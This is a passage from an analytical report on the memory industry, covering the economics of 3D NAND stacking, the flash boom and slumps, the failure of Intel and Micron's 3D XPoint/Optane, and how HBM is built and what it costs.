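where n is the number of layers, Cf the cost of the steps that all the layers share, and Cv the cost of adding one layer. Suppose that Cf is 50 and Cv is 1. The cost per bit is then 3.1 with 24 layers, 2.0 with 48, 1.5 with 96 and 1.3 with 192. Each doubling saves less than the one before, and the cost can never fall below Cv. Deeper holes are also harder to etch, so Cv itself may rise.

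Stacking cells in layers provides the density, so the cells themselves can be large again. A flat cell covers about 4F² of silicon, where F is half the spacing of the printed lines, and Toshiba's 3D cell covers 6F² ÷ n, where n is the number of layers. At 15 nanometres, a flat cell covers 900 square nanometres. A 3D chip needs 17 layers to match that if F is 50 nanometres, and 43 if F is 80. The right value of F is uncertain. *Improving 3D NAND Flash Memory Lifetime by Tolerating Early Retention Loss* (2018) gives 30 to 50 nanometres for 3D flash, while the industry's 2015 roadmap, reprinted in *Critical Need for a National Initiative in Low Temperature Plasma Research* (2020), gives 80. Samsung's results fit the smaller values better. Samsung said in a 2014 press release, reposted by TechPowerUp, that its 32-layer chip had more than doubled output per wafer compared with its flat chips.

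A larger cell holds more electrons and is farther from its neighbours. Samsung said its first 3D chip was two to ten times as reliable as its flat chips and wrote data twice as fast. Those are the seller's own figures, but the 2017 survey also reported that 3D flash suffered less from interference, at least for the time being.

Stacking finished chips, as HBM does, is a different technique from building layers of cells inside one chip. It shortens the wires and saves space, but it doesn't lower the cost per bit, because every chip in the stack must still be fully manufactured. The two techniques can be combined. Toshiba (2017) announced a prototype that used through-silicon vias to join several 3D flash chips, each with many layers of cells, to move data faster with less power.

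### The conversion that caused a shortage

Toshiba presented its method for making 3D flash at a conference in June 2007. Its test cells drifted by less than half a volt after 10,000 rewrites, and in *Toshiba Develops New NAND Flash Technology* (2007) the company estimated that 32 layers would give ten times the density of a standard chip of the same generation. Samsung sold the first 3D chip, which had 24 layers, in August 2013 after nearly ten years of research. It moved to 32 layers in May 2014 and to 48 in August 2015 (Samsung, 2015). Toshiba's first product, also with 48 layers, came out that year, eight years after its paper. Both companies had done the basic work before the boom, presumably with money from ordinary flash sales.

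The other makers began converting their factories to 3D flash in 2016. TrendForce (2016), a market-research firm, estimated that 3D chips would supply about 30% of flash bits by the end of that year and more than half by the third quarter of 2017. It expected total wafer capacity to grow by only 6% in 2017 because makers were re-equipping lines that had produced flat flash. Many were also still struggling to get enough working chips from their 64-layer designs.

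The result was a shortage. The first quarter is usually quiet for phones and computers, but in 2017 the loss of flat-flash capacity kept supplies tight anyway, according to DRAMeXchange (2017), TrendForce's memory division. That September, DRAMeXchange's *TrendForce Says NAND Flash Market to Regain Balance in 2018* (2017) reported that demand had exceeded supply since the third quarter of 2016, mainly because companies other than Samsung were slow to convert to 3D. It estimated that 3D production would make up over half of Samsung's flash capacity at the end of 2017, compared with 40% to 50% at Micron and its partner Intel, about 30% at Toshiba and Western Digital, and 20% to 30% at SK Hynix. Samsung sold $4.7 billion of flash in the second quarter of 2017, 11.6% more than in the first, according to I-Connect007's *NAND Flash Prices to Keep Rising in 3Q17* (2017).

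Demand was strong too. The best-selling version of Apple's iPhone 7 had 128 gigabytes of storage, and other phone makers followed. TrendForce expected demand for solid-state drives, which use flash in place of a spinning disk, to grow by 60% in 2017. DRAM prices also rose in these years, though DRAM went through no comparable conversion. *Memory Mania* (Patel, Wang and Xie, 2026) attributes that rise mainly to companies buying servers with more memory in each. The conversion therefore explains the flash shortage much better than it explains the memory boom as a whole.

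The new lines turned the shortage into a glut once they began to work properly. In September 2017 DRAMeXchange forecast that flash output would grow by 42.9% in 2018 and demand by 37.7%. It expected demand to fall by up to 5% in the first quarter of 2018 while output rose by more than 5%. Makers had also ordered new buildings at the top of the market, as they had in 2006. Toshiba began building a flash factory in Yokkaichi in March 2017 and scheduled its first output for 2019.

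### The slump of 2019

In the quarter to May 2019, Micron's revenue was $4.8 billion, 39% less than a year earlier (Micron, 2019). Its cost of goods sold fell by only 4%, so lower prices probably account for most of the drop in revenue. Gross margin fell from 61% to 38%. Micron stayed profitable throughout, earning $6.3 billion in the year to August 2019 and $2.7 billion in the year after (Micron, *DRAM portfolio strengthened with 1z ramp*, 2020).

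SK Hynix depended almost entirely on memory and had a harder time. In 2018 it earned a record operating profit of 20.8 trillion won, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'Earnings Shock' SK Hynix, Securities Firms Predict Losses*. In 2019 it cut investment and output but still spent more cash than it brought in, TechPowerUp (2020) reported.

### From the pandemic to a 31-week stockpile

The Covid-19 pandemic caused the next boom, as people working and studying at home bought computers and the companies serving them bought servers. According to Patel, Wang and Xie, buyers afraid of running short placed the same order two or three times, until memory makers could no longer tell real demand from panic buying. Prices peaked in 2021. Makers had been cautious about adding capacity since the previous slump, and late deliveries of equipment held them back further.

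Then customers stopped ordering. SK Hynix's inventories rose 75% during 2022 to 15 trillion won, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix Inventory Assets Reach 15 Trillion Won*. In the first quarter of 2023, the industry held 31 weeks of stock (Hutcheson, 2025, *DRAM Super-Cycle?*).

In Micron's 2023 financial year, average prices fell by a percentage in the low 50s for flash and in the high 40s for DRAM, according to Micron's *Form 10-Q* (2023). Micron's *Increasing demand and disciplined supply improving industry outlook* (2023) shows that revenue fell from $30.8 billion to $15.5 billion, while the cost of goods sold was $17.0 billion, including $1.8 billion for writing down the value of unsold chips. Micron lost $5.8 billion that year. Its storage business, which sells flash drives and chips, lost 91 cents for every dollar of revenue in the last quarter. SK Hynix had an operating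 loss of 7.7 trillion won in 2023, or 24% of its revenue, according to SK hynix's *Reports first quarterly profit in a year*.

### Which spending the makers cut

Micron's accounts separate research from factory spending, so they allow a direct comparison.

| Change on a year earlier | Revenue | Research | Factories and equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to September 2020 | −8% | +7% | −16% |
| Year to August 2023 | −49% | 0% | −36% |
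| Quarter to August 2023 | −40% | −14% | −60% |

In both slumps Micron cut factory spending far more than research. Research rose from 10% of its revenue in 2022 to 20% in 2023, and has fallen to 3.5% during the present boom. The share moves mostly with revenue, because Micron's research spending stays fairly steady while memory prices double or halve.

Micron's research spending fell during its 2023 financial year, although the annual total was unchanged. It spent $849 million in the first quarter, then $788 million, $758 million and $719 million, before returning to $845 million in the quarter to November 2023. Micron explains in its filing that research costs depend mainly on how many trial wafers it processes, and on equipment and pay. In that last quarter it was processing fewer trial wafers than a year earlier, and so running fewer experiments, but higher pay kept its research spending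 about the same.

SK Hynix planned to cut its 2023 investment by more than half from 19 trillion won, according to *Chipmaker suffers quarterly loss for first time in 10 years* (Park, 2023). Its research spending had reached a record of about 4.8 trillion won in 2022, up 22.7%, although the slump covered only the later part of that year. The investment cuts were uneven. Silicon Semiconductor reported that SK Hynix would keep investing in DDR5, low-power memory for phones and HBM3, none of which are flash. In January 2024, when HBM was already selling well, the company's plans for flash still focused on efficient investment and lower costs, according to TrendForce.

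### Did layer counts keep rising?

Layer counts rose through both slumps. Kioxia's flash had 96 layers in 2018, 112 in 2020 and 162 in 2022, and passed 200 in March 2023, during the worst losses. Micron opened an expanded flash plant in Singapore in August 2019 to prepare for new generations, as Micron (2019) announced. Its *Form 10-K* (2019) from that autumn describes the move to 96 layers and plans for 128. By September 2023, Micron was making nearly all its flash with 176 or 232 layers and reported good progress on the next generation.

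3D flash developed faster than the industry had forecast. The 2015 roadmap projected 96 to 128 layers in 2022 and no more than three bits per 3D cell before 2030, but Micron was already shipping large numbers of chips with four-bit cells in 2020.

Makers keep adding layers in a slump because it is one of the few ways to lower the cost of each bit they are selling at a loss, but this also makes the glut worse. Patel, Wang and Xie point out that makers do not halt these transitions when demand weakens, so output keeps growing well into a downturn. By June 2023 Micron had decided to start close to 30% fewer wafers in both flash and DRAM (*Further reducing wafer starts to approach 30% in both DRAM and NAND*, 2023). But a line that moved from 176 to 232 layers, with the same number of bits in each layer, would get 32% more bits from every wafer, so starting 30% fewer wafers would reduce its output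 by only about 8% (0.70 × 1.32 = 0.92).

A slump's effect on research takes years to appear in layer counts, however, because each generation takes years to develop. The profits of 2017 and 2018 probably paid for much of what reached the market in 2019 and 2020. Any delay caused by the missing trial wafers of 2023 would have shown up a few years later.

### Why 3D flash lasted

3D flash has lasted because it made storage cheaper for many kinds of buyers, so factories still had customers when demand from one group weakened. When growth in phone sales slowed, phone makers put more storage in each phone. TrendForce expected more than half of new laptops to have solid-state drives by the end of 2017, and data centres were buying them too. In 2023 demand fell nearly everywhere and makers sold flash below cost, but none of the large makers went back to flat chips, which would have lost them more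 money.

The manufacturing method has lasted too, since a factory that etches holes through 96 layers can use much of the same equipment for 128. In its 2020 financial year, Micron raised the expected life of the equipment in its flash factories from five years to seven, partly because it was reusing so much of it. The change also lowered that year's depreciation by about $675 million, which gave Micron a second reason to make it. Engineers have also extended the method. China's YMTC makes the stack of cells on one wafer and the control circuits on another, and the new flash designs for AI start from 3D cells. *Bit Cost Scalable (BiCS) technology for future ultra high density memories* (2013), by the method's inventors, proposed using it for other kinds of memory.

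The boom of 2016 to 2018 was only partly responsible for the industry's move from flat to 3D flash. Flat flash could not be shrunk much further, and Samsung had started to convert while prices were ordinary, so the other makers would have had to follow eventually. High prices probably helped them pay for the conversion, which was itself one cause of those prices.

It is uncertain how much longer stacking more layers can keep lowering costs. Micron lists a possible limit on further stacking among its business risks, and *Critical Need for a National Initiative in Low Temperature Plasma Research* calls etching a 512-layer stack an extreme case.

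### What the slumps say about three DRAM makers

Lee forecast in 2015 that the DRAM cycle would disappear once only three large makers remained, but it continued. Flash is a useful comparison because it had more large sellers. In its 2023 filing, Micron named four main competitors in memory and storage, and two of them, Kioxia and Western Digital, made flash but sold almost no DRAM. If having only three large sellers had steadied DRAM prices, they should have fallen much less than flash prices, but at Micron they fell almost as much. This evidence covers one company in one year, and a Chinese ban on some purchases of Micron's products in May 2023 may have distorted its figures. Still, it supports Hutcheson's objection that fewer sellers cannot prevent a slump that starts with demand.

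With fewer makers, the industry may have reacted sooner. In 2007 and 2008, most DRAM makers kept expanding for more than a year after prices had fallen close to cash cost. SK Hynix announced in October 2022 that it would halve its investment, before it had reported a quarterly loss. Inventories were back to normal by 2024, and Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron all survived.

Credit also helped them survive. Micron borrowed $6.7 billion in its 2023 financial year, and its long-term debt rose from $6.8 billion to $13.1 billion. Few banks would have lent that much to a memory maker in the winter after Lehman failed, when Qimonda went bankrupt.

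## 3D XPoint: a new memory that found too few buyers

3D flash gave existing customers a cheaper version of something they already bought. In the same years, Intel and Micron tried to sell 3D XPoint, a new kind of memory that no computer was yet designed to use. This storage-class memory was meant to fall between DRAM and flash in speed and price. The companies announced it in 2015, and Intel gave it up in 2022 after losing about $7 billion, by outside estimates.

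### What Intel and Micron announced

In July 2015, Intel and Micron (2015) presented 3D XPoint (pronounced "cross point") as the first new category of memory since NAND flash in 1989. They said that it kept its data without power, was up to 1,000 times faster than flash, could be rewritten up to 1,000 times as often and was ten times as dense as DRAM. Micron made the chips in Lehi, Utah, and Intel sold them under the brand name Optane.

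Neither company would say what the cells were made of. Analysts soon concluded that XPoint was a phase-change memory, though Intel never openly admitted it, according to Blocks and Files' *Intel at 3D exit point*. Phase-change materials are glass-like compounds that conduct current easily when crystalline and resist it when disordered. A pulse of current switches the material between these states, and a weaker pulse is used to read the state by measuring the resistance. Intel had worked on the idea for decades. Coughlin and Handy (2022), in *Persistent Memories*, trace it from a 256-bit chip in 1970 to a 128-megabit product in 2007, and say XPoint used the same materials but switched them by a different mechanism.

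A DRAM cell needs a transistor to connect it to its wires, but an XPoint cell has none. XPoint has a layer of parallel wires, a second layer above it at right angles, and a cell at every crossing. To reach one cell, the chip puts half of the necessary voltage on that cell's row wire and the other half, with opposite polarity, on its column wire. The cell where the two wires cross gets the full voltage, and every other cell along them gets half.

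Each cell also has a selector, a thin film that blocks current until the voltage passes a threshold between half and full. Without it, current would leak through thousands of neighbouring cells and drown out the signal. Because the selector sits on top of the cell and takes up no silicon, the factory can build a second layer of cells over the first.

The first chip had two layers and held 128 gigabits. Blocks and Files (2019) put the area of a cell at roughly half that of a DRAM cell. At that size, two layers would fit about four bits into the space of one DRAM bit, which is a large gain but well short of ten.

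### Between DRAM and flash

Optane drives, used in place of flash drives, went on sale in 2017. Optane memory modules, which plugged into the same slots as DRAM, followed in 2018, and the first Intel processors that could use them came in 2019. The project was about two years late, according to Gwennap's *Intel Finally Gives Up on Optane*.

*Basic Performance Measurements of the Intel Optane DC Persistent Memory Module* (Izraelevitz, Yang and colleagues, 2019) reports about 330 hours of tests on the modules at the University of California, San Diego. A read from a random address took 305 nanoseconds, compared with 81 for DRAM in the same machine. Six modules together reached 39.4 GB a second for reads but only 13.9 GB a second for writes. The modules' advantage was capacity, as one processor in the test machine had 1.5 terabytes of Optane and 192 GB of DRAM.

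The modules could run in two modes. In Memory Mode, the processor used its DRAM as a cache for the Optane, and the system appeared to software as having one large ordinary memory that lost its data when the power went off. Two widely used database programs, Memcached and Redis, ran 8.6% and 19.2% slower in this mode than on DRAM alone. In App Direct Mode, programs wrote straight to the Optane and their data survived a power cut. The database engine RocksDB, rewritten for this mode, ran 3.5 times faster than before, but a rewritten Redis ran only 20% faster.

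Around 2017, Computerworld reported that DRAM cost a little over $5 a gigabyte and flash about 25 cents. The research firm Gartner expected XPoint to cost large buyers about $2.40. In 2019, Intel's guide price for a 128 GB Optane module was $577, while a DRAM module of that size cost about $4,500, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel Optane DIMM Pricing*. This comparison exaggerates the saving, because the largest DRAM modules cost far more per gigabyte than ordinary ones. Optane also cost more per gigabyte in larger modules, from about $4.50 for the smallest to $13 for the largest. Jim Handy of the research firm Objective Analysis calculated that a server with 6 terabytes of mixed DRAM and Optane cost 30% less than one with DRAM alone, Blocks and Files reported in July 2019.

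Optane drives were five to seven times as fast as flash drives, not 1,000 times, because every request still had to pass through the computer's layers of storage software. Handy thought the extra speed did not justify the price for most uses.

### The volume trap

XPoint needed less silicon per bit than DRAM, so it should have been cheaper to make. Flash was once in the same position. A flash chip that stores one bit per cell needs about half as much silicon as a DRAM chip with the same capacity and circuit size, yet flash cost more per gigabyte than DRAM until 2004. Handy told Blocks and Files that makers' output of flash wafers first reached a tenth of their output of DRAM wafers that year.

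Handy concluded that a new memory has to reach about a tenth of DRAM's wafer volume before its costs can match DRAM's. The rule comes from a single case, but the reasons for it are general. A new process needs its own engineers, machines and trial wafers, and at low volume their cost is spread over few chips. Costs also fall with accumulated output, as they did for each generation of DRAM. XPoint could borrow little from older memories because, according to Tom's Hardware's *3D XPoint*, it used over 100 new materials and needed new factory tools.

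Suppose that a new memory costs its maker $1.2 billion a year in factories and engineers, whatever the output, plus $1 for each gigabyte:

cost per gigabyte = $1 + ($1.2 billion ÷ gigabytes made)

DRAM sells for $5 a gigabyte. The new memory is slower, so buyers will pay only half as much, $2.50. If the maker produces 200 million gigabytes a year, each one costs $7 to make. Nobody will buy it at $7, since DRAM is cheaper and faster, and at $2.50 the maker loses $900 million a year. To break even at that price, it has to produce 800 million gigabytes a year, four times its present output, and it can sell that many only by keeping the price low while it loses money.

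*3D XPoint Market Update* (Handy, 2019) reports that the price of DRAM fell by 59% between January 2018 and 2019. After the same drop in this example, DRAM costs $2.05 per gigabyte, the new memory has to sell for about $1.03, and each gigabyte contributes less than 3 cents towards the fixed costs. The break-even volume rises to about 48 billion gigabytes, even though the maker has done nothing wrong and its process is as good as before.

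Flash got through this stage because its customers needed permanent storage, which DRAM could not provide. XPoint had no such protected market, because it competed with DRAM for working memory and with flash, which cost a tenth as much, for permanent storage.

Months after the announcement, Handy (2015) warned in *3D XPoint* that Intel and Micron would have to sell millions of chips at a loss before it made sense for anyone to use them. He still expected them to succeed, because Intel had a reason to accept the losses. In an example from Handy (2017), Intel loses $10 on each XPoint chip but sells a processor for $50 more. Micron would lose the same $10 and gain nothing. Micron also made DRAM, so an XPoint module might displace one of its own, more profitable products.

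Adding layers helped XPoint less than it had helped flash. XPoint's wires change direction from one layer to the next, so the factory has to print each layer separately with its finest and most expensive equipment. Toshiba's engineers had avoided this approach in flash because it brought no further savings beyond about three layers. Intel's second generation of XPoint had four layers, and its modules were faster but held no more data.

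By 2022 the total capacity of Optane sold was, at an optimistic estimate, a thirtieth that of DRAM. Coughlin and Handy calculated that at that rate its costs would not match DRAM's until 2028.

### How it ended

Micron left first. In its *3D XPoint Update Call* (16 March 2021), executives told investors that the underused Utah factory was costing the company over $400 million a year. (Coughlin and Handy's slides give about $400 million a quarter, which is probably a slip.) Micron stopped development immediately, citing "insufficient market validation" for the spending needed to make XPoint on a large scale.

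Texas Instruments agreed to buy the factory for $900 million and use it to make other chips. Micron valued the tools and other assets that it kept or sold to other buyers at another $600 million, according to its *Fiscal Q3 2021 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2021). Micron still had to write off $435 million because it had valued the factory in its accounts at more than the sale price.

Intel was left with no large factory for XPoint and about two years' stock of unsold chips. In July 2022 it announced that it would wind down Optane, and wrote off $559 million of inventory (Smith 2022, *Intel To Wind Down Optane Memory Business*).

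Gwennap estimates Intel's earlier losses at $7 billion, and Coughlin and Handy put them at more than $7 billion. Intel never published a total. Clarke, in *Does phase-change memory ride again with Sandisk?*, reports a loss of $576 million on sales of $392 million for 2020, although Blocks and Files' *Optane's 2020 half billion dollar operating loss* assigns that sales figure to 2021. Clarke estimates only that losses from 2017 to 2022 may have exceeded a billion dollars, not counting the earlier years of research. The $7 billion figure probably depends on an inference, because in his 2019 slides Handy compares the profits of Intel's storage division with those of flash makers and attributes the gap to XPoint. With that method, any trouble in Intel's ordinary flash business would count as an Optane loss.

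### Why so few people bought it

Price is the simplest explanation, but XPoint's own costs were only part of it. Between 2015 and 2022, the price of a bit of DRAM roughly halved and the amount a server could hold roughly quadrupled, according to Specbranch's *Rest in Peace, Optane*. Fewer customers therefore needed Optane to get a large memory. Meanwhile, Samsung and Kioxia built flash drives that were nearly as fast as Optane drives. Handy (2023), in *Riding the Long Tail of Optane's Comet*, compares the alternatives roughly as follows.

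| Option | Keeps data without power | Speed compared with DRAM | Cost compared with DRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optane module | yes | 30% | 50% |
| DRAM module with backup power | yes | 100% | 200% |
| Fast flash drive | yes | 0.1% | 20% |
| More DRAM | no | 100% | 100% or more |

Intel also made the modules work only with its own Xeon processors. This shut out servers with AMD chips, which became a larger share of the market as AMD grew. In the quarter when Intel gave up Optane, its data-centre revenue fell 16% from a year earlier, while AMD's rose 83%. But the restriction also made the subsidy worthwhile. If AMD's customers could have bought Optane, Intel would have lost $10 a chip on those sales without selling the more expensive processor. The restriction also doesn't explain the poor sales of Optane drives, which used the standard connection for solid-state drives.

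Software was an obstacle for customers who wanted data to survive a power cut. A processor writes first to its own cache, so a sudden failure can lose the new data and leave old data in the module. Intel added instructions that push data out of the cache, and programmers had to put them in the right places. The survey *Persistent Memory File Systems* (2023) found no consensus among developers about where to use such memory, and noted that the fastest file systems required extensive rewriting of applications. Micron told investors that broad adoption would take years of effort across the industry. But Memory Mode required none of this work, so customers who only wanted cheap capacity could have bought Optane without changing their programs.

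Both companies also cited CXL (Compute Express Link), an open standard for attaching memory to a processor, as a reason for leaving. It uses PCIe, the wiring that already connects drives and graphics cards. The processor reads and writes the attached memory with its ordinary instructions, but more slowly than the memory in its own slots. The DDR standard for DRAM cannot handle writes that are slower than reads, or two memories of very different speeds side by side. CXL allows for varying delays, so almost any type of memory can be attached. Several servers can also share a pool of memory and divide it as their needs change.

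Intel had solved the problem of mixed speeds for Optane with a private version of DDR, which it would have had to redesign for DDR5 and every later generation. Handy explains in an article also called *Persistent Memories* that CXL removed the need for those redesigns.

CXL can't have caused the weak sales of 2017 to 2021, because Intel's first processors to support it went into volume production later. But CXL did change what the two companies expected from the next few years. Micron argued that memory products using CXL would need less new software and would shrink XPoint's market further. In principle, XPoint could also have used CXL, which would have opened it to every processor maker, but by then Micron was looking for a better return elsewhere.

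Optane drives were not restricted to Intel processors, and Memory Mode did not require software to be rewritten. Neither produced the volume that XPoint needed, which suggests that price was the main obstacle.

Some of the work on Optane carried over into later designs. Handy credits Optane with making engineers think seriously about using memories of different speeds in one machine, and Intel, which had worked on that problem, helped found CXL. *Rethinking PM Crash Consistency in the CXL Era* (2025) suggests that CXL's mechanism for saving cached data before a power failure may reflect Optane's lessons. Other companies, including IBM, were working on similar connections at the time, so CXL would probably have appeared in some form without Optane.

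### What has come back

Alper Ilkbahar, who ran Intel's Optane business, now leads memory technology at the flash maker Sandisk. In February 2025 he told investors that Sandisk was developing "3D Matrix Memory", with speed similar to DRAM's, four times DRAM's capacity and half its cost per bit. Clarke infers that it is a phase-change memory because Sandisk's diagrams show two decks of cells where wires cross. Sandisk has not confirmed this. The company plans to attach the memory through CXL. Its test chips hold 4 and 8 gigabits, and Ilkbahar gave no date for a product.

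Sandisk says this project began in 2017, before the surge in AI spending. In 2023, the US Air Force's research laboratory awarded the company $35 million for a radiation-resistant memory that uses the technology. AI demand has given Sandisk a stronger pitch to investors. High-bandwidth flash, another of its projects, is meant to fill much the same gap between DRAM and flash.

The Chinese company Numemory is closer to a product. Its NM101 chip holds 64 gigabits, half as much as the first XPoint chip, and also uses phase-change cells at crossing wires. Blocks and Files' *Numemory reinvents Optane storage-class memory* reports that the company claims ten times the speed of flash and five times the endurance, far more modest than the claims made for XPoint in 2015. In Numemory's design, the selector stores the bit, so each crossing needs fewer films.

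Numemory had planned to make 10,000 units a month by the end of 2025, and an investor committed 10 billion yuan to factories, according to TechPowerUp's *Numemory Releases Optane Successor*. If a unit is one chip, that is only 80 terabytes a month, about as much as twenty large flash cards hold. The size of the investment suggests that a unit is a wafer, which would mean factory-scale production. Numemory had not published the chip's read delay, which would show whether it can work as memory or only as fast storage.

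Three other families of memory also keep data without power. *New Memories for Inference & General-Purpose Compute* (Sainio, Handy and Coughlin, 2026) described the state of these families and of phase-change memory in January 2026.

| Type | What holds the bit | State in January 2026 | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic (MRAM) | the direction of magnetism in a thin film | in volume production, both inside other chips and as separate chips | writing takes a large current |
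| Resistive (ReRAM) | a conducting path through an insulator | in limited production inside other chips | finding a good selector |
| Ferroelectric (FRAM) | the electrical polarity of a crystal | many units sold, but on few wafers | the present material does not shrink, and its replacement is struggling to reach production |
| Phase-change (PCM) | the crystalline or disordered state of a material | one processor with built-in memory, after XPoint's failure | writing takes a lot of energy, and heat disturbs the cells |

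Magnetic memory leads because it avoids the volume trap. Microcontrollers, the small processors in cars and appliances, keep their programs in NOR flash, an older type of memory that reads quickly. Makers cannot shrink NOR below about 28 nanometres, so microcontrollers with smaller features need a replacement. SRAM has nearly stopped shrinking too. A new memory built into such a chip competes with NOR or SRAM rather than DRAM. In Coughlin and Handy's figures from 2022, a separate SRAM chip cost $12 a megabyte at retail, about 4,000 times as much as DRAM, so a memory made in small numbers can be priced well above DRAM and still compete. Demand for these replacements would remain if AI spending fell.

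Sainio and colleagues see no major effort to commercialise phase-change memory, and they write in their slides that what Intel learned is "not being used". However, they list Sandisk among the companies working on phase-change memory, and the head of Optane took at least some of Intel's knowledge there.

### Would Optane have sold in 2026?

Optane would probably have found many more buyers in 2026 as a cheap substitute for DRAM, because high DRAM prices raise what customers will pay for a slower alternative. In the worked example, if DRAM rose from $5 to $10 a gigabyte and the new memory sold for $5, the break-even volume would fall from 800 million gigabytes to 300 million. Tom's Hardware reported that a hobbyist ran Kimi K2.5, a model with a trillion weights, at about four tokens a second on 768 GB of Optane modules and one small graphics card.

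Four tokens a second is slow for a commercial service, and the cause is low memory bandwidth. A model that reads 40 GB of weights for each token could produce at most about one token a second from six Optane modules, compared with about 410 from eight HBM4 stacks. Kimi K2.5 runs faster than its size suggests because it uses only a small part of its weights for each token. Micron had already told investors in 2021 that the growth of AI was making bandwidth between processor and memory a tighter limit.

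Storing KV caches between a user's messages would have suited Optane better. Designers are already adding a layer for these caches. TrendForce (2026) describes one between a server's own drives and shared storage, and Kiyawat and Skadron (2026) propose memory attached through CXL. A 32K-token cache for the 70-billion-weight model described earlier is about 10.7 GB. Six Optane modules could return it in 0.27 seconds, while one flash card at 4 GB a second would need 2.7 seconds.

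But ten such cards together would be as fast as the Optane, with far more capacity. Optane was best at small, scattered reads, but a KV cache moves in large blocks, which flash handles well. Endurance would have been a better reason to choose Optane, since a busy service constantly rewrites its caches, which wears out flash.

Keeping the Utah factory from the spring of 2021 until the shortage began in 2025 would also have cost Micron over $400 million a year, or at least $1.6 billion in total, and those years included the slump in which it lost $5.8 billion. Restarting 3D XPoint production in 2026 would be no easier, because a maker with a spare cleanroom can fill it with ordinary DRAM, which customers already want and every server can use.

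## High-bandwidth memory: from unwanted product to the centre of AI hardware

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) went on sale to the public in June 2015, a month before Intel and Micron announced 3D XPoint, and like XPoint it had too few buyers for years. HBM was easier to sustain because it uses ordinary DRAM cells. Manufacturers could spread the cost of developing the cells over all the DRAM they sold, and had to fund only the stacking separately. From 2022, AI companies bought as much HBM as the industry could make. Engineers had been working on it for about fifteen years by then, so it is possible to separate what the AI boom paid for from what already existed.

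### How a stack is built

An HBM stack starts as DRAM wafers that go through extra steps. The factory makes through-silicon vias by etching narrow holes into each wafer, filling them with copper, and grinding the wafer down from the back until the copper shows through. It then adds solder bumps to both faces, cuts the wafers into chips, and stacks the chips on a base die, which passes data between the stack and the processor. The bumps connect each chip's vias to those of its neighbours, so a signal from the top chip can run straight down through the others. The top chip needs no vias, and makers leave it thicker so that it doesn't break during handling.

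The finished stack sits beside the processor on an interposer, a slab of silicon that holds the wiring between them. A DDR5 module sends data over 64 wires, an HBM3E stack over 1,024 and an HBM4 stack over 2,048. Each wire carries data at a broadly similar speed, as Silicon Almanac's *Chips on chips* explains, so an HBM4 stack delivers about 40 times as much data as the module mainly because it has more wires. A circuit board has no room for that many wires, but the wiring on an interposer is at least ten times as dense, and the stack sits less than a tenth of a millimetre from the processor.

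Wires this short require the stacks to sit along the processor's edges. According to *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025), only two of the four edges are free for memory, because the other two carry connections to the rest of the system. With so little room, makers increase capacity by adding layers to each stack.

HBM makers have to fill the gaps between the stacked chips. Micron and Samsung put a film between each pair of chips and press them together with heat, one layer at a time. SK hynix stacks all the chips, melts the solder bumps between them in one pass, and injects a liquid that hardens around the bumps. This method, called mass reflow moulded underfill, is much faster, and the hardened liquid carries heat away better than the film does. The method also puts less force on the bumps, so SK hynix can add extra ones just to conduct heat.

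Ma and Patterson list the limits of each generation as follows.

| Generation | Introduced | Connections | Speed of each (Gb/s) | Bandwidth per stack | Most DRAM chips | Most capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 2013 | 1,024 | 1.0 | 128 GB/s | 4 | 4 GB |
| HBM2 | 2016 | 1,024 | 2.4 | 307 GB/s | 8 | 8 GB |
| HBM2E | 2019 | 1,024 | 3.6 | 461 GB/s | 12 | 24 GB |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 1,024 | 6.4 | 819 GB/s | 12 | 24 GB |
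| HBM3E | 2023 | 1,024 | 9.8 | 1,254 GB/s | 16 | 48 GB |
| HBM4 | 2026 | 2,048 | 8.0 | 2,048 GB/s | 16 | 64 GB |

The first stacks on sale held 1 GB rather than the 4 GB limit in the table, and some HBM4 runs much faster than the limit listed there. HBM4E, an improved version of HBM4, was at the sample stage in 2026.

Nvidia's V100 had four HBM2 stacks and its Rubin chip has eight HBM4 stacks, so at these speeds bandwidth per processor has grown about 13-fold. At the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, a Micron engineer said that the calculating speed of AI processors roughly triples every two years, while HBM bandwidth less than doubles (황, 2026, *마이크론 "AI 성능 병목은 메모리⋯연산 속도 못 따라가는 HBM"*).

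### Why stacking costs more

Each added layer is another chance to ruin the stack. If a chip joins successfully with probability y, the chance that N chips all do is

y^N

At 99% per layer, a 12-layer stack succeeds about 89% of the time (0.99¹² = 0.886). The result falls quickly when y is lower.

| Success per layer | 8 layers | 12 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 89% | 85% |
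| 98% | 85% | 78% | 72% |
| 95% | 66% | 54% | 44% |

A failed stack also wastes the chips in it that worked. A maker that goes from 12 layers to 16 has to cut its failure rate per layer from 1% to about 0.75% to keep the same share of good stacks. The formula overestimates the yield of tall stacks, because slight tilts that are harmless in a few layers can add up over many.

Patel and colleagues think makers lose even more chips before stacking begins. The upper chips get their power through the lower ones, and because refreshing DRAM uses a lot of power, the voltage drops on the way. In HBM3E, SK hynix spread its power vias around the whole chip and used almost six times as many, which cut the drop on one supply line by up to 75%. The layout of these vias is one of the main differences between the makers' designs.

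Vias take up space too. Using the same generation of its technology for both, SK hynix fitted 0.296 gigabits into a square millimetre of DDR4 but only 0.16 into a square millimetre of HBM3, so the HBM needed 1.85 times as much silicon for the same data. An 89% success rate in stacking raises this to about 2.1 times. Micron told the same conference that HBM uses about three times as much silicon as DDR5 and that the gap widens with every generation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Faulty chips could account for much of the remaining difference, though the density figures are for older chips than Micron's.

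Some stacks fail after they are sold. Patel and colleagues report that HBM is the most common cause of failures in AI processors. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, HBM problems caused 17% of the unplanned interruptions, according to figures that Micron took from Meta's paper and presented at Hot Chips.

Ma and Patterson find that the price per gigabyte of HBM rose 35% between 2023 and 2025, while that of DDR4 fell 46% between 2022 and 2025. They attribute the rise to the growing difficulty of making taller stacks with denser chips. Their source for HBM is a 2024 report from the bank Citi, so the 2025 figure was presumably a forecast. Prices include the maker's profit as well as its costs.

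The pattern reversed in 2026. According to figures from the research firm Counterpoint, reported by GamesBeat, the average price of HBM was lower in the second quarter than a year earlier, while ordinary DRAM had become far more expensive. HBM3E had become cheaper, and the more expensive HBM4 was late. Counterpoint expected HBM prices to rise sharply in 2027, following those of ordinary DRAM. Ma and Patterson expect the old pattern to return in the long run, and the costs of stacking support this view.

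### A memory for graphics cards

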